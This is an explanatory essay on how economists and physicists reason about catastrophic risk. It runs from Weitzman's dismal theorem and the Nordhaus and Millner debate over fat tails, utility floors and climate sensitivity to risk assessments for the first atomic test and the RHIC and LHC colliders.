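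Weitzman showed that this result does not depend on a normal curve. Even if Y has a lowest possible value for each s, it has none overall when s is uncertain. The result also holds for any positive η, and for any utility function whose relative risk aversion stays above some positive number as consumption approaches zero.

Weitzman acknowledged that John Geweke had described the case of a normal distribution in 2001. According to Nordhaus, Geweke showed that expected utility is finite at every level of risk aversion if people know the mean and variance of log consumption, but can become infinite if they must learn both from data. In 1999 Michael Schwarz had proved much more generally that an unknown scale produces a power-law tail. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, credits Weitzman with combining the two results and working out what they might mean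 for climate policy.

### The floor on consumption

Weitzman set a floor D, a starvation level of consumption below which a person dies, and so avoided concluding that anyone should pay an infinite price. He tied the floor to the value of a statistical life, which measures how people trade consumption against small risks of death.

Let λ be this value as a multiple of a person's consumption. If λ is 100, the person needs 1% more consumption to accept an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death. With the utility of death set at 0, λ works out as (D^(1−η) − 1)/(η − 1), and solving for the floor gives

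D = [1 + (η−1)λ]^(−1/(η−1)).

If η is 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ). Weitzman took a λ of about 100 from studies of individual lives, which puts the floor at about 0.01, or 1% of present consumption. He thought λ should presumably be much higher for the survival of civilisation or of life on Earth. A λ of 1,000 would put the floor at about 0.001.

The dismal theorem states that, for any given amount of data and any given prior of this form, the price of a sure unit of future consumption grows without limit as λ does, although it is finite for every finite λ. Giving future utility less weight does not prevent this, since any β above zero multiplies a quantity that has no limit. This was relevant to climate economists, who had been arguing mainly about how heavily to discount the future.

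A simpler example without a fat tail shows how much depends on λ. Weitzman calculated that if λ is 1,000 and η is 2, the person would give up about 83% of consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. The other figures in the table follow from the same formula.

| λ | Floor D | Share of consumption given up to remove a 0.5% risk | Share given up to remove a 0.05% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
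| 100 | 0.01 | 33% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 83% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 98% | 83% |

Making λ ten times larger has the same effect as making the catastrophe ten times more likely. Weitzman thought that λ could at best be known to within a factor of ten.

With a fat tail, lowering the floor also brings in worse outcomes. Suppose m is 11 and λ rises from 1,000 to a million, lowering the floor from 0.001 to 0.000001. The chance of reaching the floor falls by a factor of roughly a thousand, but marginal utility there rises by a factor of a million, so the worst outcomes contribute about a thousand times as much to the price as before. The cap matters here as it does in the tripling version of the St Petersburg game, where most of the expected loss comes from outcomes close to the cap.

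For any fixed λ, enough observations make the chance of falling near the floor negligible, and the price approaches its value for a known s. Weitzman thought asteroid impacts were close to this case, because astronomers know a good deal about orbits and past collisions. But for any fixed amount of data, the floor still matters if λ is large enough.

### How warm the planet might get

Applying the theorem to climate change requires some idea of how likely extreme warming is. Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in average surface temperature if carbon dioxide concentrations double and stay doubled. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2°C to 4.5°C, and could not exclude much higher values. Weitzman looked at the upper ends of the estimates in 22 studies the IPCC had cited, and took them to imply a 5% chance that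 climate sensitivity is above 7°C and a 1% chance that it is above 10°C.

Weitzman then allowed for carbon that warming might release, such as methane from thawing permafrost. Without feedbacks, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. If feedbacks account for a fraction g of the total warming, the total is 1.2/(1 − g)°C. He used an estimate by Margaret Torn and John Harte that carbon releases add about 0.067 to g.

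| Warming without carbon releases | g | g with carbon releases | Warming with carbon releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 0.60 | 0.67 | 3.6°C |
| 7°C | 0.83 | 0.90 | 11.5°C |
| 10°C | 0.88 | 0.95 | 22.6°C |

The same addition makes little difference to a moderate estimate but more than doubles the highest one. Weitzman rounded the results to a 5% chance of warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of warming above 20°C, over roughly two centuries. He called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

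The IPCC's 2021 assessment kept its best estimate of climate sensitivity at 3°C but narrowed the likely range to 2.5°C to 4°C and gave a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C, so Weitzman's 5% chance of more than 7°C now looks much too high. The newer range does not show how fast the probability falls beyond 5°C, and the IPCC's definition of climate sensitivity excludes the carbon releases that Weitzman added.

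The feedback formula also suggests why the tail might be fat. When g is close to 1, a slight increase in g produces a huge increase in warming. Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker showed in 2007 that if uncertainty about g follows a normal curve, the density of climate sensitivity S falls only as 1/S². Weitzman's *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011) compared a Pareto distribution with a normal one, both fitted to a 50% chance of exceeding 3°C and a 15% chance of exceeding 4.5°C.

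| Climate sensitivity of at least | Pareto | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 7 in 10 million |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 3 in 10 billion |

People who agree about the middle of the range can therefore disagree by a factor of 20,000 about the chance of 10°C.

Weitzman thought that even a fat tail of temperatures would hardly affect policy if extreme warming did only mild damage. He criticised the standard assumption that damage depends on the square of the warming, which economists had fitted to small temperature changes. In the version he examined, from Nordhaus's DICE model, warming of 10°C reduces output by only 19%. With that loss, an economy growing at 2% a year would be 44 times its present size after two centuries instead of 55 times, as if it had grown at 1.9% a year without any damage. Weitzman acknowledged that Nordhaus had never meant the formula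 for such high temperatures.

### Nordhaus's conditions for an infinite loss

Nordhaus published a first critique in January 2009 and expanded it in the 2010 draft. He distinguished three degrees to which extreme events can affect a decision, and illustrated them with a rule about how far to build from an earthquake fault. Planners might start with earthquakes that have at least a 1% chance of happening each year, then add rarer and rarer ones.

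- **Tail irrelevance:** adding rarer earthquakes makes little or no difference to the best distance.
- **Weak tail dominance:** it makes a large difference, but the best distance eventually settles down.
- **Strong tail dominance:** the best distance keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400, 1,000 and so on, so no distance is ever the best.

The dismal theorem describes strong tail dominance. Nordhaus used a simpler model to show when this happens. Suppose that the probability density of future consumption c is proportional to c^k when c is close to zero, so that a smaller k means a fatter tail. Utility near zero is proportional to −c^(1−η), for η above 1. (Nordhaus writes α for η.) Multiplying the two gives −c^(k+1−η), and the total of this down to zero is finite only if

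k + 2 − η > 0.

If η is 2.5 and k is 1.5, the left side is 1 and expected utility is finite. If η is 3.5 and k is 1, it is −0.5 and expected utility is minus infinity. Leaving out constant factors, the effect of a floor in each case is as follows.

| Floor on consumption | Expected disutility, η = 2.5 and k = 1.5 | Expected disutility, η = 3.5 and k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 18 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 61 |
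| 0.000001 | about 1 | about 2,000 |

As in the earlier Pareto example, a fat tail is not enough by itself to make the expected loss infinite.

Weitzman's price depends on expected marginal utility, which is finite only if k + 1 − η > 0, a stricter condition than the one for expected utility. In Nordhaus's first example, k + 1 − η is exactly 0, so expected marginal utility is infinite, although he described it as finite. With a floor on consumption, it is finite and grows slowly as the floor falls, from 4.6 at a floor of 0.01 to 6.9 at 0.001.

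Nordhaus also pointed out that he gave consumption itself a power-law tail, while Weitzman gave one to the logarithm of consumption. Weitzman's assumption is much stronger, because it makes the density of consumption near zero behave almost like 1/c, which corresponds to k = −1. The condition for finite marginal utility then becomes −η > 0, which no risk-averse person satisfies. The price is therefore infinite for every positive η in Weitzman's model, but only for some values in Nordhaus's.

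To estimate how fat the tail is in practice, Nordhaus examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by at least 15% in 11% of the periods, and by more than half in 1.1%. He took k to be about 3 and concluded that expected marginal utility would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which he considered higher than normal. But his estimates of k describe the probability of a fall beyond a given size, and the exponent of the density is one lower, so the threshold should be about 3. For the largest falls, he estimated k at 2.4, which is not far above the η of 2 that Weitzman used. These were also disasters in single countries, most of which could still trade with the rest of the world or receive aid from it, so a worldwide collapse might have a different tail.

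Nordhaus objected to the utility function as well. If η is above 1, utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. This implies that people should pay $10 trillion for a defence against an asteroid that might destroy everything, whether the probability of impact is 10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻²⁰ or 10 to the power of minus one million. Nordhaus thought that societies would tolerate a tiny risk of zero consumption if removing it were ruinously expensive. He proposed treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

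He also disputed the temperature figures. Weitzman averaged the upper limits of several studies, which overstates uncertainty if the studies contain independent information. For example, suppose one study estimates an average from 10 observations and another from 10,000. Averaging their upper limits gives a figure more than fifteen times as far from the true average as the limit from the combined data.

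Nordhaus used a 400,000-year Antarctic ice record to propose an upper bound on climate sensitivity. Temperature and carbon dioxide rose and fell together over that period, but some of the correlation arose because temperature affected carbon dioxide, so the record should overstate the warming effect of carbon dioxide. It gave an estimate of about 11°C per doubling of carbon dioxide, and he suggested cutting off the distribution at around 12°C. A firm upper bound would rule out strong tail dominance in his model, although 12°C of warming would still be a catastrophe.

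### What a policy can change

The dismal theorem gives the value of an extra unit of future consumption, but it does not include a choice between policies. Nordhaus argued that this limits its use in cost-benefit analysis, because even an infinite loss does not affect the choice between policies if none of them can prevent it.

John Horowitz and Andreas Lange, and separately Larry Karp, made a related objection in 2009, which Millner restates. Even if the first small unit of future consumption is infinitely valuable, it does not follow that people should give up everything for the future. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that future consumption will be zero unless people set something aside now, and that otherwise they will be so rich that more consumption hardly matters. With η = 2 and β = 1, the first unit set aside has unlimited value. But once they have set aside an amount a, future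 consumption cannot fall below a, and a further unit is worth only 1/10,000 × 1/a². The best amount to set aside is about 1% of present consumption. Karp also found that the best amount was about as sensitive to the discounting of future utility as to the probability of catastrophe, which casts doubt on Weitzman's suggestion that catastrophic risk makes the debate about discounting secondary.

This reply assumes that people can pass consumption to the future with certainty. Millner considered that unrealistic for climate change, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that a catastrophe is possible under many policies. Cutting emissions makes a catastrophe less likely. In Weitzman's 2011 fat-tailed example, holding greenhouse gases at the equivalent of 500 parts per million of carbon dioxide instead of 700 reduces the chance of at least 10°C of warming from 3.2% to 0.83%.

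Millner therefore extended the theorem to a choice between policies. In his model the density of extreme warming T falls as 1/T^g, and consumption falls as 1/T^γ because of climate damage. (This g is the exponent of the tail, not the strength of the feedbacks.) A stricter policy can raise g and make the tail thinner. Expected utility is finite only if

g > 1 + γ(η − 1).

The DICE model has a γ of 2, so if η is 2, g must be above 3. Roe and Baker's distribution of climate sensitivity has a g of 2, so it fails this test, but the Pareto curve in Weitzman's example has a g of about 4 and passes. Weitzman had also estimated a steeper damage function, with a γ of about 6.7. With that γ, g must be above 7.7, so both distributions fail.

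If a strict enough policy raises g past the threshold, the best policy must be at least that strict. If no policy does, every policy has an expected utility of minus infinity, so the theory cannot rank them. Millner also considered temporarily capping warming and raising the cap step by step. As the cap rises, the best policy either approaches giving up all present consumption or approaches no limit at all.

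Other economists hoped to avoid the problem by limiting temperature. Climate sensitivity describes warming after the climate has fully adjusted, and the adjustment time grows roughly with the square of the sensitivity. In a simple model by Millner, warming after a time t therefore cannot exceed a constant times √t, however high the sensitivity is. But limiting temperature does not necessarily limit loss. The standard damage functions leave some consumption at any finite temperature, even one far too hot for people to survive. If consumption instead reaches zero at some high but possible temperature, and η is at least 1, any positive probability of that temperature gives an expected utility of minus infinity. The result then comes from the utility function alone, without fat tails or unknown scales.

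### Weitzman's reply

Weitzman answered the first version of Nordhaus's critique in March 2009 with *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He accepted that changing the utility function or cutting off the distribution could remove the infinity. But the resulting finite number would depend on the function or cutoff chosen, and he saw no good evidence for choosing one cap over another. Nordhaus criticised utility functions with constant relative risk aversion for producing extreme results, but he used one in his own climate model. Weitzman thought this criticism helped show that Nordhaus's own conclusions depended on the choice of function.

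Weitzman agreed that it was unclear how best to combine the studies' temperature estimates. He thought most of the studies used different models and methods, rather than being repeated samples from a single model. Even if Nordhaus's objection reduced the chance of warming above 10°C from 5% to 2%, Weitzman would still have found that chance disturbing.

Nordhaus had also suggested that people could wait, learn more and change course if the climate turned out to be very sensitive. Weitzman doubted that they would learn in time. By his figures, about 70% of the carbon dioxide that people add to the air remains after 10 years, 35% after 100 and 20% after 1,000, and no technology could remove it on a large scale. The oceans also absorb heat slowly, so much warming might already be unavoidable by the time anyone recognised the danger. He admitted that this kind of learning could in principle decide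 the debate, and that nobody had modelled it properly.

Weitzman then considered a policymaker who thinks that Weitzman and a critic with a thin-tailed model are equally likely to be right. The policymaker should lean towards caution, because wrongly ignoring the fat tail would be much worse than wrongly guarding against it. Rendall later developed this argument with the example of fire insurance. The argument works only for finite losses, so the policymaker still needs a cap on losses before weighing the two opinions.

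Nordhaus worried that accepting the theorem would leave people anxious about endless unlikely disasters. Weitzman replied that there were only about half a dozen serious candidates besides climate change, including pandemics, biotechnology, nuclear proliferation and runaway computer systems, and that each might deserve its own rough estimate. In the original article, he explained why he worried less about some of these. Countless genetic changes have already undergone natural selection, which gives some reason to doubt that genetically modified crops could overrun wild species. The chance of a large asteroid strike in the next two centuries was thousands of times lower than his 1% estimate for climate disaster, though a lower estimate of extreme warming would shrink that gap considerably.

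Weitzman's practical recommendations were fairly moderate. He thought economists should study the worst cases more closely, test several damage functions, and tell policymakers how much the results depend on them. He favoured stronger cuts in emissions than the standard models advised, but could not say how much stronger. He also called for research into geoengineering, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, as an emergency measure, though he warned that it could have serious side effects. He did not want to abandon cost-benefit analysis, and thought economists should respect its conclusions where they hold up under different assumptions.

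In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2011) concluded that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies. Weitzman had also said the theorem's relevance must be judged case by case. They still disagreed about the burden of proof, which Weitzman placed on anyone who ignored the fat tail. Nordhaus thought the theorem's assumptions were too strong to justify this.

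### How bad to make the worst case

Millner concluded that the objections about fat tails and policy were valid against Weitzman's original model, but that economists could extend the model to meet them. He was more persuaded by the objections to the utility function. The axioms of expected utility theory do not specify a utility function, and he saw no reason to keep one that gives unacceptable answers in a catastrophe.

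He did question Weitzman's choice of prior. It is unclear why uncertainty about future consumption should have the symmetries that justify a power-law prior. Choosing the distribution with maximum entropy, another standard method, gives a prior that falls exponentially as s grows. This removes the power-law tail, but Weitzman's price is still infinite if log consumption is normal for each s, because e^(η²s²/2) grows faster than the prior falls. The price would be finite if s had an upper limit, or if the prior fell faster than that term grows.

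Millner's alternative is a utility function that behaves much like Weitzman's at high consumption but stays finite at zero:

U(c) = ζ(ν + c/η)^(1−η).

Here ζ is a constant that gives utility the right sign, and ν determines how much an extra unit of consumption is worth to someone with nothing. Any ν above zero makes the price finite, even if consumption might fall to zero. In Millner's example, with η = 4 and a very fat tail, raising ν from 0.001 to 1 reduces the price by a factor of about 100 million. Raising it above 1 makes little difference. Millner took this as evidence that sensible values of ν can give stable answers, though someone who thinks catastrophe is much worse could choose a lower value and get an enormous price.

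He also argued that a bounded utility function keeps sufficiently unlikely events from deciding the choice of policy, even when the bound is very large. He relied on Graciela Chichilnisky's theorem that if one option has a higher expected utility than another, there is some small probability ε such that changing the outcomes of events less likely than ε cannot reverse the ranking. However, ε depends on the bound. If two policies differ by 1 unit of expected utility and the worst possible loss is a billion units, ε may be only about one in a billion, so catastrophes with a probability of 1% or even one in a million could still decide the choice.

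Someone therefore has to decide how bad a catastrophe would be for society. Nordhaus had pointed out that people spend little on preventing asteroid impacts. Millner warned against inferring society's values from what a sample of people would pay, because the sample might leave out a few extremely risk-averse people. In his example, every person has a bounded utility function, but risk aversion varies without limit across the population. Adding up everyone's utility can then give minus infinity at a positive level of consumption, because the most risk-averse people lose so much, however few they are. He acknowledged that this result requires an unlimited range of risk aversion and a particular way of combining people's preferences.

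Weitzman's model also holds population constant, even though people die as average consumption approaches zero. Millner preferred to multiply the number of people alive by the amount by which their average utility exceeds a fixed critical level, the level at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. If the population shrinks fast enough as consumption falls, this total stays finite even when average utility does not. Extinction then counts as the loss of the value that people would otherwise have had, rather than as infinite misery. The size of that loss depends on how many people would have lived, how good their lives would have been, and the critical level, which Millner thought the public should settle through debate.

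## The atomic bomb test and particle colliders

A climate policy changes the odds of catastrophe over decades, and governments can revise it along the way. But before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, and again before starting two particle colliders, physicists had to decide whether to run an experiment that could destroy the world if they had misunderstood the physics. In each case the possible loss was so large that the break-even probability was tiny. Most of the argument was about whether any calculation could show that the real probability of disaster was even smaller.

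### Igniting the atmosphere

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. In 1941 Enrico Fermi suggested that the heat of a fission explosion might make nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, fuse and release more energy. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) reports that Edward Teller took up this idea, and that the next big step came in July 1942, when he met Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and other physicists at Berkeley. According to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023), Teller also suggested in 1942 that a bomb might fuse the hydrogen in air and water and start a chain reaction that would consume the atmosphere.

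Konopinski, Teller and a third physicist, Marvin, examined the danger in the Los Alamos report LA-602. They concentrated on nitrogen, which makes up most of the air and releases far more energy than oxygen when its nuclei react. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it. Reacting nitrogen nuclei throw out fast particles, which heat the nuclei around them. But the hot nuclei also pass energy to electrons, which give it off as radiation. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes. The three physicists found that, at every temperature, the region would lose energy faster than it produced it.

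Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger, for example that two nuclei react whenever they touch. They called the ratio of energy losses to energy gains the safety factor. It shrank as the temperature rose, to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV (roughly 100 billion degrees). That margin alone would be thin, but reaching such a temperature would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, far bigger than any then under consideration. In so large a fireball, electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, which the safety factor left out.

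*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) points out that LA-602 mentioned a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way. LA-602 also called for further work because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. It gave neither a numerical probability of disaster nor enough information to calculate one.

Hackaday places the report before the test of July 1945, but Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates it to 1946, so nobody can have relied on it in deciding to go ahead. Bethe later said, in an interview in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, that by the time of the test he had been completely certain the air would not ignite. His one worry was that the initiator, a part of the bomb he had helped to design, might not work.

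### Compton's three in a million

The best-known number in this story comes from Arthur Compton, a scientific leader of the bomb project. Compton later recalled, in an account retold by Nautilus, that Robert Oppenheimer had told him a bomb might ignite the oceans or the air. Compton told the novelist Pearl Buck that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

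Buck published the interview in *American Weekly* on 8 March 1959. According to Kent, Compton said he had decided not to proceed if the chance of global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives the odds as one in three million, which is one-ninth of Kent's figure. Inside Science reports that the physicist H. C. Dudley wrote of three parts in a million when he revived the story in 1975, which supports Kent's version.

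If three in a million is the break-even probability, the end of humanity is about 333,000 times as bad as giving up the bomb. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. A smaller gain justifies less risk, so the threshold should have fallen when Germany surrendered, two months before the test, because the gain no longer included avoiding slavery under the Nazis.

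It is doubtful that Compton's limit was ever a rule for making the decision. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation had produced the figure. But he noted that Compton apparently never corrected Buck, although the story made Compton look as if he had gambled with humanity's future. Kent inferred that Compton probably did say it, and that he considered a risk of about three in a million borderline acceptable. In April 2000 Kent asked Bethe about it through an intermediary. Bethe thought that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head", and that it was "far, far too large". He considered the analysis in LA-602 definitive and thought it left no meaningful probability to state.

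Bethe was less absolute in public just after the war. *Time* quoted him telling a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946) called public concern about a chain reaction "very well taken" before examining it. Neither remark supports Compton's number. The only evidence that anyone used a limit of three in a million is a magazine interview published fourteen years after the test and an inference from Compton's silence after it appeared. This is better evidence of what risk Compton found tolerable in 1959 than of how he or anyone else decided in 1945.

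### Strangelets and the cosmic-ray argument

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. A letter in *Scientific American* raised the fear that it might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was impossible, but mentioned another hypothetical danger, particles called strangelets. He thought a strangelet disaster "not plausible", yet his reply set off the controversy, as Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts.

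Ordinary matter contains two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter would also contain many strange quarks, and a strangelet is a small lump of it. If strange matter were more stable than ordinary matter, a negatively charged strangelet would attract a nucleus, absorb it and grow. It might then capture electrons, become negative again and repeat the process until it had converted the whole Earth. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because it would gather a cloud of electrons and behave like an unusual atom.

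Brookhaven's director asked the physicists Jaffe, Busza, Sandweiss and Wilczek to review the dangers. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, first released in 1999 and revised in 2000, covers three dangers.

- **Black holes:** on a scale where a black hole forms at about 1, a generous estimate for RHIC was 10⁻²².
- **Vacuum decay:** empty space might not be in its most stable state, and a violent enough collision might start a transition that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.
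- **Strangelets:** for a disaster, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk and last long enough in small lumps, its stable form would have to be negatively charged, and RHIC would have to be able to make it.

They thought each of the conditions for a strangelet disaster was unlikely, especially the last. A heavy-ion collision is extremely hot, while a strangelet is cold and tightly bound, so making one would be like producing an ice cube in a furnace. One model, which they thought erred toward overstating the danger, gave a probability of about 2 × 10⁻³⁵ of making a typical negatively charged strangelet during RHIC's planned ten years.

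They also used the cosmic-ray argument, which Piet Hut and Martin Rees had applied to vacuum decay in 1983. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space that have been colliding with matter and with each other for billions of years. Suppose each collision has probability q of causing a disaster. If N similar collisions have already occurred in nature, the expected number of disasters is Nq. Since none has happened, q is probably not much more than 1/N, so the chance of disaster in n accelerator collisions is at most about n/N.

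Cosmic rays have produced about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei in the part of the universe that could have affected us by now. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, which gives an upper bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the probability that it would trigger vacuum decay. Gold is much rarer than iron in cosmic rays, so the bound for collisions between gold nuclei was weaker, at 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

Strangelets are harder to rule out in this way. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon since it formed without turning it into strange matter. But when a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, the products fly off at nearly the speed of light, and later collisions would probably break up a strangelet before it stopped. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge at low speed and survive. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) therefore looked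 at the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space.

Strangelets from such collisions would drift in the gas between the stars until new stars formed from it, and would then destroy those stars in explosions resembling supernovae. Let q be the probability of making a slow strangelet in one collision. Dar and colleagues estimated that the material of an average star would contain 10¹⁶q strangelets. A galaxy has about 25 billion such stars, so over ten billion years it would lose 2.5 × 10¹⁶q stars a year. Typical galaxies have fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years, and Dar and colleagues allowed strangelets to cause at most half that number, so q has to be below 10⁻¹⁹. RHIC would make 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the chance of disaster was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years.

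This argument also has a gap. A strangelet might last for more than a ten-millionth of a second, long enough to start growing at RHIC, but decay before a star could form around it. Such strangelets would be consistent with the evidence from both the Moon and the stars only if they also always emerged at low speed. Jaffe and colleagues thought the assumptions about lifetime and speed contrived, and the one about speed bizarre. They conceded that observation alone gave no completely satisfactory bound, but did not think one was necessary. They argued that no bound is possible if people may assume arbitrarily poor physics in search of a worst case.

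### From a small probability to expected deaths

Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, set aside the theoretical arguments and asked whether the bounds from observation were reassuring by themselves. He multiplied them by the world's population, then about six billion. The table also shows this calculation for the other bounds.

| Evidence and assumptions | Bound on the chance of disaster over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
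|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron collisions, at the energy of an older accelerator | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Moon: gold hitting iron, at the energy of an older accelerator | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon: iron collisions, at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Moon: gold hitting iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 | no useful bound |
| Stars: fast destruction of the Earth | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Stars: slow destruction of the Earth | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |

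A risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ is about the same as an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack. On the usual assumptions that people are averse to risk and that N deaths are at least N times as bad as one, a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. Kent doubted that anyone would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He guessed that most people would put the acceptable number below about ten.

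These figures are upper bounds, and the real risk might be zero. Kent stressed this, but argued that a bound is reassuring only if people would still run the experiment knowing that the risk equalled the bound. Dar and colleagues had written that their result made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But at a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, the chance of destroying the Earth over that period would be about 63%.

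The first version of the Brookhaven review made a similar mistake. Its bounds were ten times weaker, and it described a chance of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, Jaffe and colleagues removed such remarks and said that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent accepted this as a scientific correction, but he understood that the US government had approved the experiments based partly on the original version, and this troubled him.

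Kent then tried to derive an acceptable limit on the risk from existing policy. Under British guidelines on nuclear waste, a risk of more than one in a million a year was unacceptable, even for accidents that would typically kill only a few people. Allowing the same expected number of deaths from a catastrophe that kills six billion people gives a limit of roughly 10⁻¹⁵ a year. If humanity could otherwise survive for another billion years at its present size, extinction would mean losing about 10¹⁷ lives, and the limit becomes 10⁻²² a year. The acceptable risk is therefore ten million times lower if the cap on the loss is everyone who might ever live rather than everyone now alive.

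One objection is that these limits ignore the benefits of the experiment. Kent partly agreed. At a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸, going ahead has the higher expected utility if the gain is worth more than about 120 lives, and basic research might lead to discoveries that save far more. He replied that this argument could justify taking the risk but did not support the laboratories' claim that the risk was negligible.

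Others proposed an "asteroid test", which would allow an artificial risk if it was smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about one in a billion a year. Kent saw no reason why the existence of one danger should justify another that people could easily avoid. Nearly everyone alive today will die of natural causes within 120 years, but that would not justify an industry that killed 10,000 people a year.

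None of this refutes the theoretical case for safety. If the theory of strange matter is right, the risk was far below every limit Kent proposed. He did not try to judge how much confidence the theory deserved. That question became the main issue when CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, prepared to start a more powerful collider.

### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

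Dar and colleagues had already warned that their bound would be about 53,000 times weaker for heavy-ion collisions at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), because cosmic rays of the necessary energy are much rarer. The bound would then be only about one in a thousand over ten years. They suggested looking for better evidence or relying more on theory. For example, the bound would be about 100 billion times stronger if collisions between iron nuclei produced strangelets as readily as collisions between lead nuclei.

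In 2008, a group commissioned by CERN's management updated an earlier safety review using results from RHIC. CERN's *Safety of the LHC* explains that the LHC's higher energy makes strangelets less likely, because strange matter would be even less able to hold together in the heat. It adds that RHIC had by then run for eight years without detecting any strangelets.

Public worry about the LHC was mostly about black holes. In 1999 Wilczek gave theoretical reasons why accelerators of the time could not make them, but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory later undermined his assumptions. By 2001 physicists were proposing to use the LHC to study microscopic black holes. They expected any that formed to evaporate at once by emitting Hawking radiation, which theory predicts but nobody had observed.

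Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered this concern in 2008 with three arguments, each meant to hold if the one before it failed. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) summarises them as follows.

1. Several different physical theories imply that microscopic black holes evaporate quickly.
2. If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep any electric charge they had. Charged black holes from cosmic rays would then have stopped inside the Earth long ago. For the LHC to be dangerous even though cosmic rays have been harmless, black holes would have to lose their charge quickly without evaporating, which is hard to reconcile with known physics.
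3. If they did both, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or grow quickly enough to destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars as well. Cosmic rays would have made black holes in those dense stars, yet astronomers can see that the stars are very old.

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk but did not give a probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists have never published one, though Mangano mentioned a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. A probability that low would satisfy even Kent's strictest limit.

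### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues argued against taking such a number at face value. A safety calculation gives the probability of disaster assuming that the argument behind it is sound. Someone deciding whether to run the experiment needs the overall probability of disaster, which also accounts for the chance that the argument is flawed.

A disaster can happen in two ways, with the argument sound or with it unsound. These cases exclude each other and cover every possibility, so the total probability is the sum of the two. The probability of each case is the chance of disaster in that case multiplied by the chance that the case is the true one. This gives

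P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | unsound) × P(unsound).

The vertical bar means "given that". The calculation is the same kind of weighting that Rendall's householder used for her two advisers on fire insurance.

Suppose that a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, and that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed. Suppose also that, if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. Then

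P(disaster) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶.

Including the chance of a flaw in the report makes the estimated risk about a thousand times the report's own figure. With the 6.5 billion people alive in 2008, the expected number of deaths rises from 6.5 to about 6,500. Nearly all of this risk comes from the chance of a flaw, so lowering the report's own estimate would barely reduce it.

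| Chance of disaster according to the report | Chance of disaster after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1 in a million |

Model error therefore matters most when the stated probability is very low. An error could mean that the true risk is smaller than stated, but an estimate already close to zero can be too high by only a tiny amount.

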